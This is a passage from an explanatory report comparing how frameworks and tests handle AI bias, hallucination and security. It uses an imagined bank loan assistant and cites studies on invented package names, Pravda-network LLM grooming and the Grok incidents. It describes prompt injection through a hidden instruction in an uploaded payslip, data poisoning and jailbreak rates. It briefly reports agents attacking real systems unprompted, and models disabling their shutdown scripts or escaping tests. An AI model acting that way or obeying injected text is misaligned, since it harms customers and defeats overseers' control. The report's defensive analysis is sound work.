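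*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found rates in 2026 close to the commercial average of two years earlier. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies, although the registries block some of these names. The study estimates that collecting names on this scale would cost an attacker about $1,160.

Attackers have made little use of the opportunity so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1 per cent) within about six months, and at least one of these packages carried malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so some of the other 24 may be harmless. The models also generated at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously found to be malware and removed.

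If intent decides the label, the invented package name is a reliability failure until someone registers it for an attack. It then contributes to a security failure, even though the model's output is the same. Under a threat model, the tendency to invent names is a weakness from the start, because anyone can register a package. The rate of invention is not the attack success rate, which also depends on whether an attacker registers the name and a programmer installs it.

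Checking that a package exists before installing it, like Alice's checksum, catches accidental errors but not an adversary, who can register the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the suspicious names in their test already existed on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. Their detector therefore has a second stage, which judges a package by ten features of its name and registry entry. That stage can also be wrong, so the figure of one half is an estimate.

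### The Pravda dispute

Researchers agree on how a fake package does its damage. They disagree about why chatbots repeat claims from the "Pravda" network, a group of about 150 websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. (The name means "truth" in Russian.)

The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concludes that the sites target AI systems instead of human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, calls this tactic *LLM grooming*. The articles could enter a model's training data, which would be data poisoning, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web to answer a question.

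NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, posing as an innocent user asking whether each claim was true, a user who assumed it was, and a user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it and 18.22 per cent did neither. Six chatbots accepted the claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. The links are evidence that chatbots found the articles by searching, but little evidence about what was in their training data.

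In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots cite the Pravda sites because of *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details so obscure that only the Pravda sites covered them. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. All 34 citations came in reply to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. The team argues that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, the sites should also have appeared in answers about the widely debunked claims.

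The team also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The first criticism is fair, but the second is less so, because NewsGuard scores an answer as a refutation if it classifies the claim as misinformation. But if an answer repeats the claim and adds only a word of caution, NewsGuard does score it as misinformation.

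Later studies used other questions and got very different rates:

- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found that almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. Citing a source doesn't mean agreeing with it.
- InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos of a different Russian outlet, a foundation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or strengthened its claims, and 52 per cent refuted them.
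- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from an organisation that tracks disinformation, chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of answers.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, summarise a larger automated audit published in December. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when the questions were about Ukraine in general. When they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

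| Study | Models or chatbots | Answers | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | 15 false claims, a third of the prompts hostile | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 13 claims, from famous to obscure | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | Claims of one sanctioned foundation | About 17% |
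| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 256 | Subjects with little reliable coverage | About 70% |

Much of the disagreement about rates comes from the difference between average and worst-case failure. GDI looked for the subjects where chatbots are weakest, as an attacker would, while general questions about Ukraine are closer to what most people ask. So chatbots can be fairly reliable for the public and still be easy to mislead on a subject an attacker chooses.

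The evidence about causes doesn't distinguish well between deliberate seeding and data voids either. Both predict the pattern Alyukov and colleagues found, because a flood of false articles would have the most effect on subjects that nobody else covers. They doubt that Russia is targeting these gaps, because the Pravda sites republish indiscriminately. But a network that publishes on every subject will fill the gaps without targeting them. The false articles and the lack of better ones probably both contribute.

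Evidence of intent is indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading their narratives could "change worldwide AI", but it says a company in Crimea runs the network. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes false stories that happen to appear in search results from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. A developer may see the same article and the same wrong answer in both cases.

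Anyone can publish a web page, so a chatbot that repeats the only page it finds has a weakness, whether or not Russia planned to exploit it. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of hostile sites for models to exclude. NewsGuard warns that new sites keep appearing and that the same claims also circulate elsewhere, so such a list can't be the only defence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded Pravda and other sanctioned sites from its training data, but this doesn't protect a chatbot that later searches the web. A chatbot could also decline to answer when it finds only weak sources. More reporting on neglected subjects would help too, though developers can't supply that alone.

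### Failures without an outside attacker

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

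In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed its own update, which had been active for 16 hours, and not the language model. The company said outdated code had added instructions to reflect the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending people, which led the bot to echo extremist posts.

Readers who saw only Grok's posts could not have told what caused them. If xAI's accounts are right, the May incident was a security failure by an insider and the July incident began as a reliability failure. But neither label fits perfectly. xAI didn't disclose the insider's motive, and the person may have considered the change an improvement. In July, Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate, which suggests that the faulty update also made it easier for hostile users to exploit.

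The remedies are easier to assign. Access limits and a change log address the unauthorised edit, and testing on hostile posts before release addresses the faulty update. xAI gave both explanations, and outsiders can't verify them.

During tests in 2026, some AI agents attacked real computer systems that their testers had not told them to attack. This was a security failure for the owners of those systems, but no outsider had manipulated the agents. A developer's threat model may therefore have to include the agent itself.

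### When protection makes something else worse

Making a model more robust to attack can lower its accuracy, and the drop may be larger for some groups than for others. Lin and colleagues see this risk in aggressive *adversarial training*, in which the developer finds the small change to each training example that most misleads the model, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway.

In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021), Han Xu and colleagues used adversarial training on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. On unaltered pictures, the model recognised 93 per cent of cars but only 65 per cent of cats. Under attack, it recognised 67 per cent of cars and 17 per cent of cats. The training set had the same number of pictures in each category, and ordinary training produced no such gap. This is probably because cats look like dogs, and a model that learns to ignore small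 changes also ignores small details that distinguish them.

Vedant Nanda and colleagues found in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2021) that small malicious changes to photographs of faces also fooled models more easily for some groups of people than for others. Xu and colleagues later narrowed the gap between object categories by giving the weakest ones more weight in training. Other researchers found that extra unlabelled pictures could improve accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, so the loss of accuracy from making a model robust isn't fixed.

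Differential privacy, which protects individual records, can reduce a model's accuracy most for small groups. In the usual method, the developer caps each training example's influence on the model and adds random noise. Suppose a training step uses 98 examples from a large group, each with an influence of 1, and 2 from a small group, each with an influence of 4 because the model fits them badly. The small group supplies 8 of the 106 units of influence, or 7.5 per cent. If the developer caps each example's influence at 1, the small group's share falls to 2 per cent, and the noise may obscure what remains.

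Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov observed this effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). Their model for guessing a person's sex from a photograph was less accurate for darker-skinned faces, and private training widened the gap. The effect can be avoided. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Leonard Berrada and colleagues took models already trained on large public datasets and used private training only for the final stage. Accuracy came within a few percentage points of the best non-private results, and their medical models showed no larger gaps between groups than non-private ones.

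Private training still reduces a model's capability more when it is used from the start. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained this way, and judged it about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. That comparison used average scores, which can hide a larger loss for a small group.

Content filters, which many companies use as guardrails, create a similar problem for speakers of some dialects. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that filters were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. The filters had learned from people's ratings, and raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect. A stricter filter would block more abuse but also silence more people who had written nothing abusive.

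Newer systems can inherit the problem from *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during post-training. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Joel Mire and colleagues found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream English. The reward models also tended to score the African American English versions lower. A developer who uses such scores to make a model safer may also teach it to avoid the dialect.

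Recent guardrails cause fewer needless refusals on average. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in an automated test from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing power. The average doesn't show who received the extra refusals. If speakers of one dialect sent 5 per cent of the messages and received all the extra refusals, their refusal rate would rise by 7.6 points, and the average increase would still be 0.38 points.

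### Measures that help with both

Some measures reduce both accidental and deliberate failures. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes to prevent invented package names by monitoring a model's output as it writes. A monitor that accepts only packages the programmer's employer has approved can block both names that match no real package and malicious packages that attackers have registered under invented names. But if the monitor accepts everything in a public registry, an attacker can still bypass it by registering the invented name there.

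Limits on what an agent can do also work regardless of the cause. If the bank requires customers to confirm every transfer, they can stop a payment that the assistant misunderstood or one that a hidden instruction triggered, but only if they read what they confirm. Similarly, a second person who reviews each change to a system prompt might catch an insider's malicious edit or a colleague's mistake.

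Differential privacy can also protect against poisoning. Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) that it limits the damage when an attacker controls only a few records, because no single record can change the model much. The protection weakens as the number of false records grows. At the bank, the cap that makes the model less accurate for a small group could also reduce the effect of the clerk's false labels against that group. To find out which effect is larger, the bank would have to compare the group's error rates with and without the cap, on data that the clerk couldn't alter.

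## How do risk frameworks place bias, reliability and security together?

If the bank caps each record's influence in training, the model's predictions for the smaller group may get worse even as the security team reports that poisoning has become harder. Whether anybody notices both effects depends partly on how the bank sorts its risks. It can borrow a published scheme, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74. Some schemes put bias, errors and attacks on one list, while others separate them or treat them all as part of security. China's framework sorts them by where they come from.

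### NIST's functions and measurements

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers the policies and responsibilities that apply throughout, such as who at the bank answers for the loan assistant. In *Map*, the bank writes down what the assistant is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the bank will accept. In *Measure*, it tests the assistant. In *Manage*, it ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. The functions break down into 72 subcategories. One of them, Manage 1.1, is the decision whether to go ahead with a system.

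Measure 2 covers tests of the seven characteristics of trustworthiness, including validity and reliability (2.5), safety in NIST's narrow sense (2.6), security and resilience (2.7), privacy (2.10), and fairness and bias (2.11). The wrong fee belongs under 2.5, the uneven referrals under 2.11, and the leak under both 2.7 and 2.10.

A list like this makes a missing test easy to notice. If the bank has paid people to attack the assistant but has never counted referrals by group, its report has results for 2.7 and a blank for 2.11. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should also document any characteristic that they won't or can't measure. All the results feed into one decision, so whoever makes it can see when a change has improved privacy but harmed a small group.

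A problem is easier to miss when it appears under one item and its cause falls under another. Suppose the clerk is still marking repaid loans as defaults. The fairness team finds a gap between groups, and the security team finds no way for an outsider to break in. Both teams have completed their items, but neither has asked whether an attack caused the gap.

The list also doesn't weight its 72 subcategories, and an organisation without time for all of them has to choose among them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes such a choice for developers of large models. Its minimum includes setting limits on acceptable risk, red teaming, and tracking risks that nobody can measure yet. It gives guidance on the separate tests under Measure 2 but includes none of them in the minimum.

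Bias does come into their minimum earlier, under Map 5.1, when developers consider whether a model could cause severe harm. The possible causes include "correlated bias and discrimination". Correlated bias matters more to a developer than to a single bank, because if twenty banks use the same model and it underrates an applicant, all twenty may refuse that person.

### The twelve risks of generative AI

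In July 2024 NIST published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks and just over 200 actions against them:

1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
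6. Harmful bias and homogenization (outputs that become too alike)
7. Human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance
8. Information integrity, which includes misinformation
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts from other suppliers

A bank will probably recognise its problems more easily here than among the seven characteristics. The wrong fee counts as confabulation, the uneven referrals count as harmful bias, and the leak concerns both information security and data privacy.

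But the twelve risks differ in kind. Confabulation is a fault in an answer, while human-AI configuration is about how people use the system. The wrong fee did harm through both, because the assistant made it up and the customer relied on it. A team that files the incident only under confabulation may try to improve the model and forget to link to the price list beside the answer.

In the profile, "information security" also covers two problems. One is attacks on AI systems, such as the payslip trick. The other is the use of AI to help people attack other computers, which has little to do with whether the bank's assistant leaks confidential information.

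### The revision of NIST's framework

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST displays a notice about the instruction above the framework's 2023 text. As the notice describes it, the instruction doesn't mention bias or fairness.

It most clearly affects Govern 3, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce. Govern 3 has organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. This has some bearing on bias, since a team with varied backgrounds may be quicker to notice harm to people unlike most of its members. The fairness test in Measure 2.11 would remain if Govern 3 were removed.

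On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft of the successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SP 2400-101). gHale reports that the draft keeps the first version's overall structure of four functions and 72 subcategories. It gives more attention to agents and generative AI and clarifies organisations' roles, but those already using version 1.0 won't need to change much. The public can comment until 8 February 2027.

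gHale's account says that the "core attributes" remain, but it doesn't mention fairness or bias. It therefore leaves open whether "fair, with harmful bias managed" is still among the characteristics, and in what words. The unchanged number of subcategories suggests that NIST reworded items instead of deleting them, though it could also have dropped some and added others. Since the draft is compatible with version 1.0, a bank that measures referrals by group can presumably go on doing so within the framework. The framework is voluntary in any case, so a bank can measure more than NIST recommends.

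NIST also publishes separate documents about attacks, including the draft taxonomy it released in November. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), another of these documents, is a preliminary draft from December 2025 that applies NIST's general cybersecurity guidance to AI. These documents give security staff far more detail than a single list item could, but staff who work only from them may never come across Measure 2.11.

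NIST takes the opposite approach to incidents and uses the word broadly. This suits the first hours after a failure, when a bank knows that something has gone wrong but not why.

### Attacks in a category of their own

The taxonomy from Eticas, an AI auditing company, draws on audits of more than fifty AI systems. Four of its ten main categories are Bias and Fairness, Privacy and Confidentiality, Reliability, and Security and Misuse. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from unintended failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines.

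The same principle applies at the lower levels. Risks are separated if they need different testing methods and merged if an auditor would always test them together. Bias and Fairness therefore contains three kinds of audit. An audit of unequal outcomes, such as the uneven referrals, needs statistics on decisions and on the groups people belong to. An audit of stereotyped or demeaning portrayals needs people who can judge content, and an audit of bias that builds up over time needs long-term monitoring. The bank can tell from the category what data to collect and whom to hire.

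Eticas draws some boundaries differently from NIST. If a power cut takes the assistant offline, NIST treats recovery as part of security, because it groups resilience with security, while Eticas puts recovery under Reliability.

The leak falls into two of the Eticas categories because the hidden text is an attack and the balance is private information. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reduce such overlaps by recording each harm separately from its causes and the ways it can surface. Under this method, worse outcomes for a protected group are a single risk, and the clerk's false labels and decades of biased lending are two of its causes. An auditor counts the harm once but still has to find out which cause produced it.

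The team demonstrated its grading method on leaks of personal data, using published test results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from March 2023. The tests placed email addresses in the model's *context*, the text it can see while it writes an answer. The model never revealed an address when the prompt had no example of a disclosure, but it did so in 51 per cent of trials after one example and in 84 per cent after three. These rates average 45 per cent, but Eticas grades by the worst result and gave the model an E, the lowest grade.

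The thresholds also depend on where the leaked data came from. If a model reveals data from its context, the most severe rating starts at 60 per cent of trials. If it reveals data memorised in training, that rating starts at 30 per cent, because the user didn't supply the data and doesn't know that the model holds it.

Eticas published these thresholds as an example but keeps most of the others private, so outsiders can't check what selection-rate ratio would give the bank an E. The company has run the whole procedure only for parts of privacy and bias. It has yet to demonstrate the procedure for reliability or security, the two categories it separates on principle.

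NVIDIA's framework for agents begins with a similar division, but Ghosh and colleagues then widen their definition of "safety" and say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, because a weakness in one component of an agent can cause harm elsewhere. The payslip trick, for example, exposed private data only because the assistant could also open other customers' files. They think the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's standard score for software flaws, is not enough to capture this.

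A security team that follows this approach will trace a flaw to the person it hurts. Harm that begins without such a flaw gets less attention. Ghosh and colleagues recorded 10,796 runs of a research agent, half for security and half for safety, which here means harmful content. Most of the runs were attacks, and neither half was designed to measure bias or ordinary hallucination, although the paper lists both as safety problems.

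### Security as the wider heading

Kato and colleagues at the research arm of the Japanese telecoms company KDDI start their AI Security Map from confidentiality, integrity and availability. They add six more properties that an AI system should have: explainability, output fairness, safety (no harm to people from poor accuracy or unexpected behaviour), accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. For each property they list what can go wrong, the attacks or other causes, the defences, and the effects on people.

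The map helps trace a failure from its technical cause to the people it harms. It has separate tables for consumers, who use the AI, and non-consumers, who don't. A team that thinks only about users could overlook the customer whose balance leaked, who may never have opened the assistant.

The map's lists of defences need to be read with more care, because a defence listed for a risk may not work against every form of it. For leaks of personal information, the map lists differential privacy, federated learning (training a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place), masking of personal details, and access control. The first two protect training data, but the bank's assistant read the balance from a customer file, so masking or access control would have been the useful defence.

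Bias and error fit the map less well. Kato and colleagues connect a loss of any of the six added properties with a loss of integrity, but they also list biased training data as a cause of unfair output and hallucination as a cause of untrustworthy output. Neither cause requires tampering. The map's remedies address bias better than this explanation does, because they include checking outputs for bias and removing it from training data.

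The networking company Cisco combines security and safety in one framework, though it often calls this its "AI Security Framework". *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as keeping AI accountable and protecting it from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety broadly, including reliable and fair behaviour.

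The categories beneath these definitions are narrower. For attacks, the framework lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 more detailed variants. For safety, it lists 25 kinds of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice. Hallucination shares a category with misinformation, which would cover the wrong fee. The framework has a category for hate speech but none for bias or discrimination. A filter that checks one output at a time for harmful content would not detect the uneven referrals.

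Cisco's framework does cover the clerk's false labels. It lists deliberate changes to training data that create bias, including tampering with labels, as supply chain threats. A bank that used only this framework could have a plan for a clerk who deliberately introduces bias but no plan for bias in records that nobody tampered with.

The detail in Cisco's framework is more useful for the leak. A tester can start from the attacker's objective of goal hijacking, choose prompt injection as the technique, and try many variants of it. Chang and colleagues also recommend combining the two halves of the framework, for example checking whether each kind of jailbreak can produce each kind of harmful content. They rate their framework against four alternatives on seven points, which do not include fairness, and give it full marks on all seven.

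Cisco's framework also uses "integrity" in two senses. In its definition of security, the word refers to tampering, but its "integrity compromise" content group contains hallucinations and unauthorised professional advice. NIST uses the word in a third sense, with "information integrity" concerning whether people can trust the information around them. A bank that combines these schemes should define "integrity" before it divides up the work.

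### China's framework

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It is translated as "safety" in the English title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the committee that sets China's national cybersecurity standards, and its Chinese name uses the same word in *wangluo anquan* ("cybersecurity"). A reader of the Chinese text therefore has no reason to expect bias and attacks to be covered in separate documents.

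The committee issued the first version in 2024 and the third in September 2026. The framework sorts risks by their source. *Inherent* risks come from defects and weaknesses in the technology, and *application* risks come mostly from the ways people use or misuse it. *Derivative* risks are effects on society, the environment and ethics, including a loss of human control over AI.

Most of what went wrong at the bank counts as inherent. TC260 divides inherent risks by the part of the technology concerned:

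| Part | Accidental failures | Attacks | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hallucination | Injection attacks, planted backdoors | Unreliable safeguards |
| Algorithm | Results that nobody can explain | | Bias and discrimination, weak robustness |
| Data | Poor labelling, flawed synthetic data | Poisoning | Leaks of personal information |
| Computing facilities and software components | | | Flaws, backdoors, interrupted computing |

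The columns, which are not TC260's own, show that its categories don't separate accidents from attacks. TC260 lists hallucination next to injection attacks because both concern the model. Bias can enter an algorithm "intentionally or unintentionally", through the choice of features and weights or through poor data. Weak robustness covers problems caused by either a changeable environment or malicious interference.

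An engineer can use this arrangement to find the part that needs repair, and TC260 groups its technical countermeasures under the same three sources. The bank would trace the wrong fee to the model, and the uneven referrals to the algorithm and the labels. TC260's description of hallucination includes answers that depart from the given context, so it covers the wrong fee even if the assistant had been given the price list.

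The leak falls under three risk categories, so the bank has three things to fix. The hidden instruction is an injection attack on the model, exposing a balance is a data risk, and the assistant's excessive access to files is an application risk of agents.

Tests for accidents and attacks are easier to confuse, since a bank could mark "robustness" as done after testing the assistant only on bad scans. The ways people contribute to bias are also less prominent than in NIST's account. The inherent risks include designers' preferences and labellers' mistakes, but not the loan officer who reads too much into a postcode.

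The term *anquan* covers very different risks. Besides a chatbot's mistakes, the inherent risks include foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies, and models that disabled their own shutdown scripts or broke out of a test into real systems. TC260 recommends grading risks by the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. If one bank's assistant quoted a wrong fee, the risk would presumably rank low, while the same error in a model that serves a whole country would rank higher.

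Frameworks are hard to match to one another because they arrange risks differently. In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 18 other frameworks, including an earlier version of China's. They matched the Chinese framework only at the level of broad categories, because it sorts risks by source, and they recorded no match for their Reliability category. Yet version 3.0 of the Chinese framework lists hallucination as its first risk.

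### The three failures side by side

The table gives the closest place for each of the bank's failures. Where two places apply, the bank needs to consider both.

| Framework | Wrong fee | Uneven referrals | Leaked balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Validity and reliability | Fairness and bias | Security; privacy |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Confabulation | Harmful bias | Information security; data privacy |
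| Eticas | Reliability | Bias and Fairness | Security and Misuse; Privacy and Confidentiality |
| NVIDIA, narrow definition | Safety | Safety | Security |
| NVIDIA, wide definition | Safety | Safety | Safety, caused by a security failure |
| AI Security Map | Misinformation | Consumer fairness | Confidentiality; privacy |
| Cisco | Hallucinations and misinformation | Safety by definition, but no category | Goal hijacking; data theft |
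| China's framework | Model risk | Algorithm risk; data risk | Model risk; data risk; agent risk |

Frameworks often list the leak in two places because people can describe it by its method or its result. The gap in Cisco's row matters more because the uneven referrals affect more applicants than the single leak does.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no one taxonomy can serve every purpose. The bank could sensibly combine NIST's list, to check that nothing is missing, with a catalogue of attacks such as Cisco's, to plan the security tests. Somebody would then have to match the findings, and such matches can be loose. The Eticas entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has ten links to eight other frameworks. The team doesn't treat any of these links as exact, partly because some frameworks list harms and others list activities, such as impact assessments.

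### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems in a repeating cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. Its controls cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, data, and information for the people concerned. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. An organisation can combine it with ISO/IEC 27001, the separate management standard for information security.

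None of the bank's three failures has a fixed category here. An auditor would ask whether the bank had assessed how the assistant affects applicants and acted on the findings. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the standard applies to an organisation's processes, not to the measured behaviour of its AI. The bank could therefore be certified and still have uneven referrals.

They nevertheless consider poor governance the main reason for failures in practice. In their experience, systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment, not because bias can't be reduced. They give no figures, and a company that sells audits has an interest in the claim. It does fit the loan assistant, since a proper impact assessment would have assigned someone to count referrals by group before launch.

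## How is one deployed system tested for all three?

Suppose the bank takes its assistant out of service after the bad month and asks one team to test it for bias, errors and vulnerability to attack before relaunching it. The bank and its results are imaginary, but the same statistical methods would apply to a real system.

### The OCC's framework as a checklist

The team takes its checklist from the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which the regulator issued on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with the framework and sets no enforceable standards in it. But the team can use it to learn what an examiner may ask.

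The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Compliance, cybersecurity and testing are separate components, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The uneven referrals fall under compliance. A bank's legal duties stay the same when it uses AI, though it may find it harder to explain an outcome or notice that it is breaking a rule. The assistant's access to every customer file matters under cybersecurity even before anybody finds a way to misuse it, because an examiner may count an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. Testing applies to all three failures, and its depth, frequency and independence depend on how much is at stake.

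None of the sixteen components has bias or fairness in its name. The closest are compliance and data governance, which includes whether data are representative. A team that followed only the headings might never count referrals by ethnic group, so this team adds that count under compliance.

Next, the team decides how much testing each of the assistant's jobs needs. The OCC's illustrative method sorts uses of AI into risk tiers. A use's tier can depend on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster also lists reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of the system's permissions as factors.

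If the assistant quotes a wrong fee when answering a question, the bank can refund the customer. But the bank can't undo the leak of a customer's balance, and an automatic refusal takes effect without anyone reviewing it. The team therefore puts reading documents and sorting applications in a higher tier than answering questions. If a loan officer reviewed every refusal, sorting might move down a tier, provided the officer had time to check the assistant's decisions and overrule them.

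The assistant may also fall under two sets of guidance. In April, OCC (2026) updated its guidance on model risk together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Its principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, while the November framework is aimed more at generative or agentic models. The language model might read an applicant's income from a payslip before a conventional scoring model sorts the application. Two groups of staff could test the two models under different guidance, and neither would learn how the score changes when the language model misses some overtime pay.

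### Matched applications

To test for bias, the team takes past applications and makes two versions of each, identical except for a marker of ethnic group, such as the applicant's first name. It first has to work out how many it needs. Suppose the assistant refers about half of all applicants and the team wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points. If the two groups consist of different applications (independent samples), each group needs

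(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400 applications.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if there is no real gap, the test will still find a significant one 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so a real 3-point gap will be significant four times out of five. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of yes-or-no decisions when half of them are yes. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a 1.5-point gap takes four times as many applications.

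Pairing greatly reduces the number of submissions needed. Incomes and debts differ between applicants, which can hide a small gap, but they are the same in two versions of one application. The share of pairs with different answers therefore replaces 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 in the formula. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8 per cent. At that rate the bank needs about 500 pairs, or 1,000 submissions instead of 8,800.

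The saving is smaller if the assistant answers the same application inconsistently, so the team also submits some applications twice without changing anything. If 10 per cent of these identical pairs got different answers, the test would need around 870 pairs even if the name had no effect on most decisions.

In the illustration, the team runs 500 pairs. The assistant refers only the version with a name from the first group in 15 pairs, and only the version with a name from the second group in 14. The gap is 0.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about −1.9 to 2.3), so the name makes little difference, if any. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 60 to 42 in the bank's past decisions, because a gap that large can be detected with only about 120 decisions per group.

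Both results can be right. A matched test changes only the marker and holds everything else constant, including any proxy for the marker. The team then varies the payslips, keeping total income the same but splitting some of it into hourly pay and overtime. Referrals drop because the assistant misses the overtime line. This affects the second group more, since more of its members work by the hour. A bank that ran only the name test would have cleared the assistant.

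### Three thousand questions

To test reliability, the team draws 3,000 questions at random from customers' past messages, and two loan officers use the price list to write the correct answers. The assistant gets every question right.

A system that answers all 3,000 test questions correctly can still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. The team can therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate near 0.1 per cent. When a test finds no errors, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. If customers ask 10,000 questions a day, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean ten wrong answers a day.

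The bound also holds only if the questions represent what customers will ask after the relaunch and the graders catch every error. If they miss half of the errors, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. The bound is for all the questions together, not for each subject. If only 60 of the 3,000 are about repaying a loan early, the subject on which the assistant misled a customer, then finding no errors in those 60 gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent for that subject.

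So the team writes 300 more questions about early repayment. Many contain a mistaken assumption, as when a customer asks for confirmation that there is no charge. The assistant gets six wrong (2 per cent), all in reply to customers who had assumed the wrong fee. The team keeps this figure separate from the first because the 300 questions are harder than the usual mix.

### A hundred attempts to get in

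The 0.1 per cent bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. None of the 3,000 questions came with a hidden instruction, so the assistant could obey every such instruction and still get a perfect score.

The team therefore hires a red team and gives it a threat model: an applicant without inside knowledge who can upload 100 documents and wants another customer's data. An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

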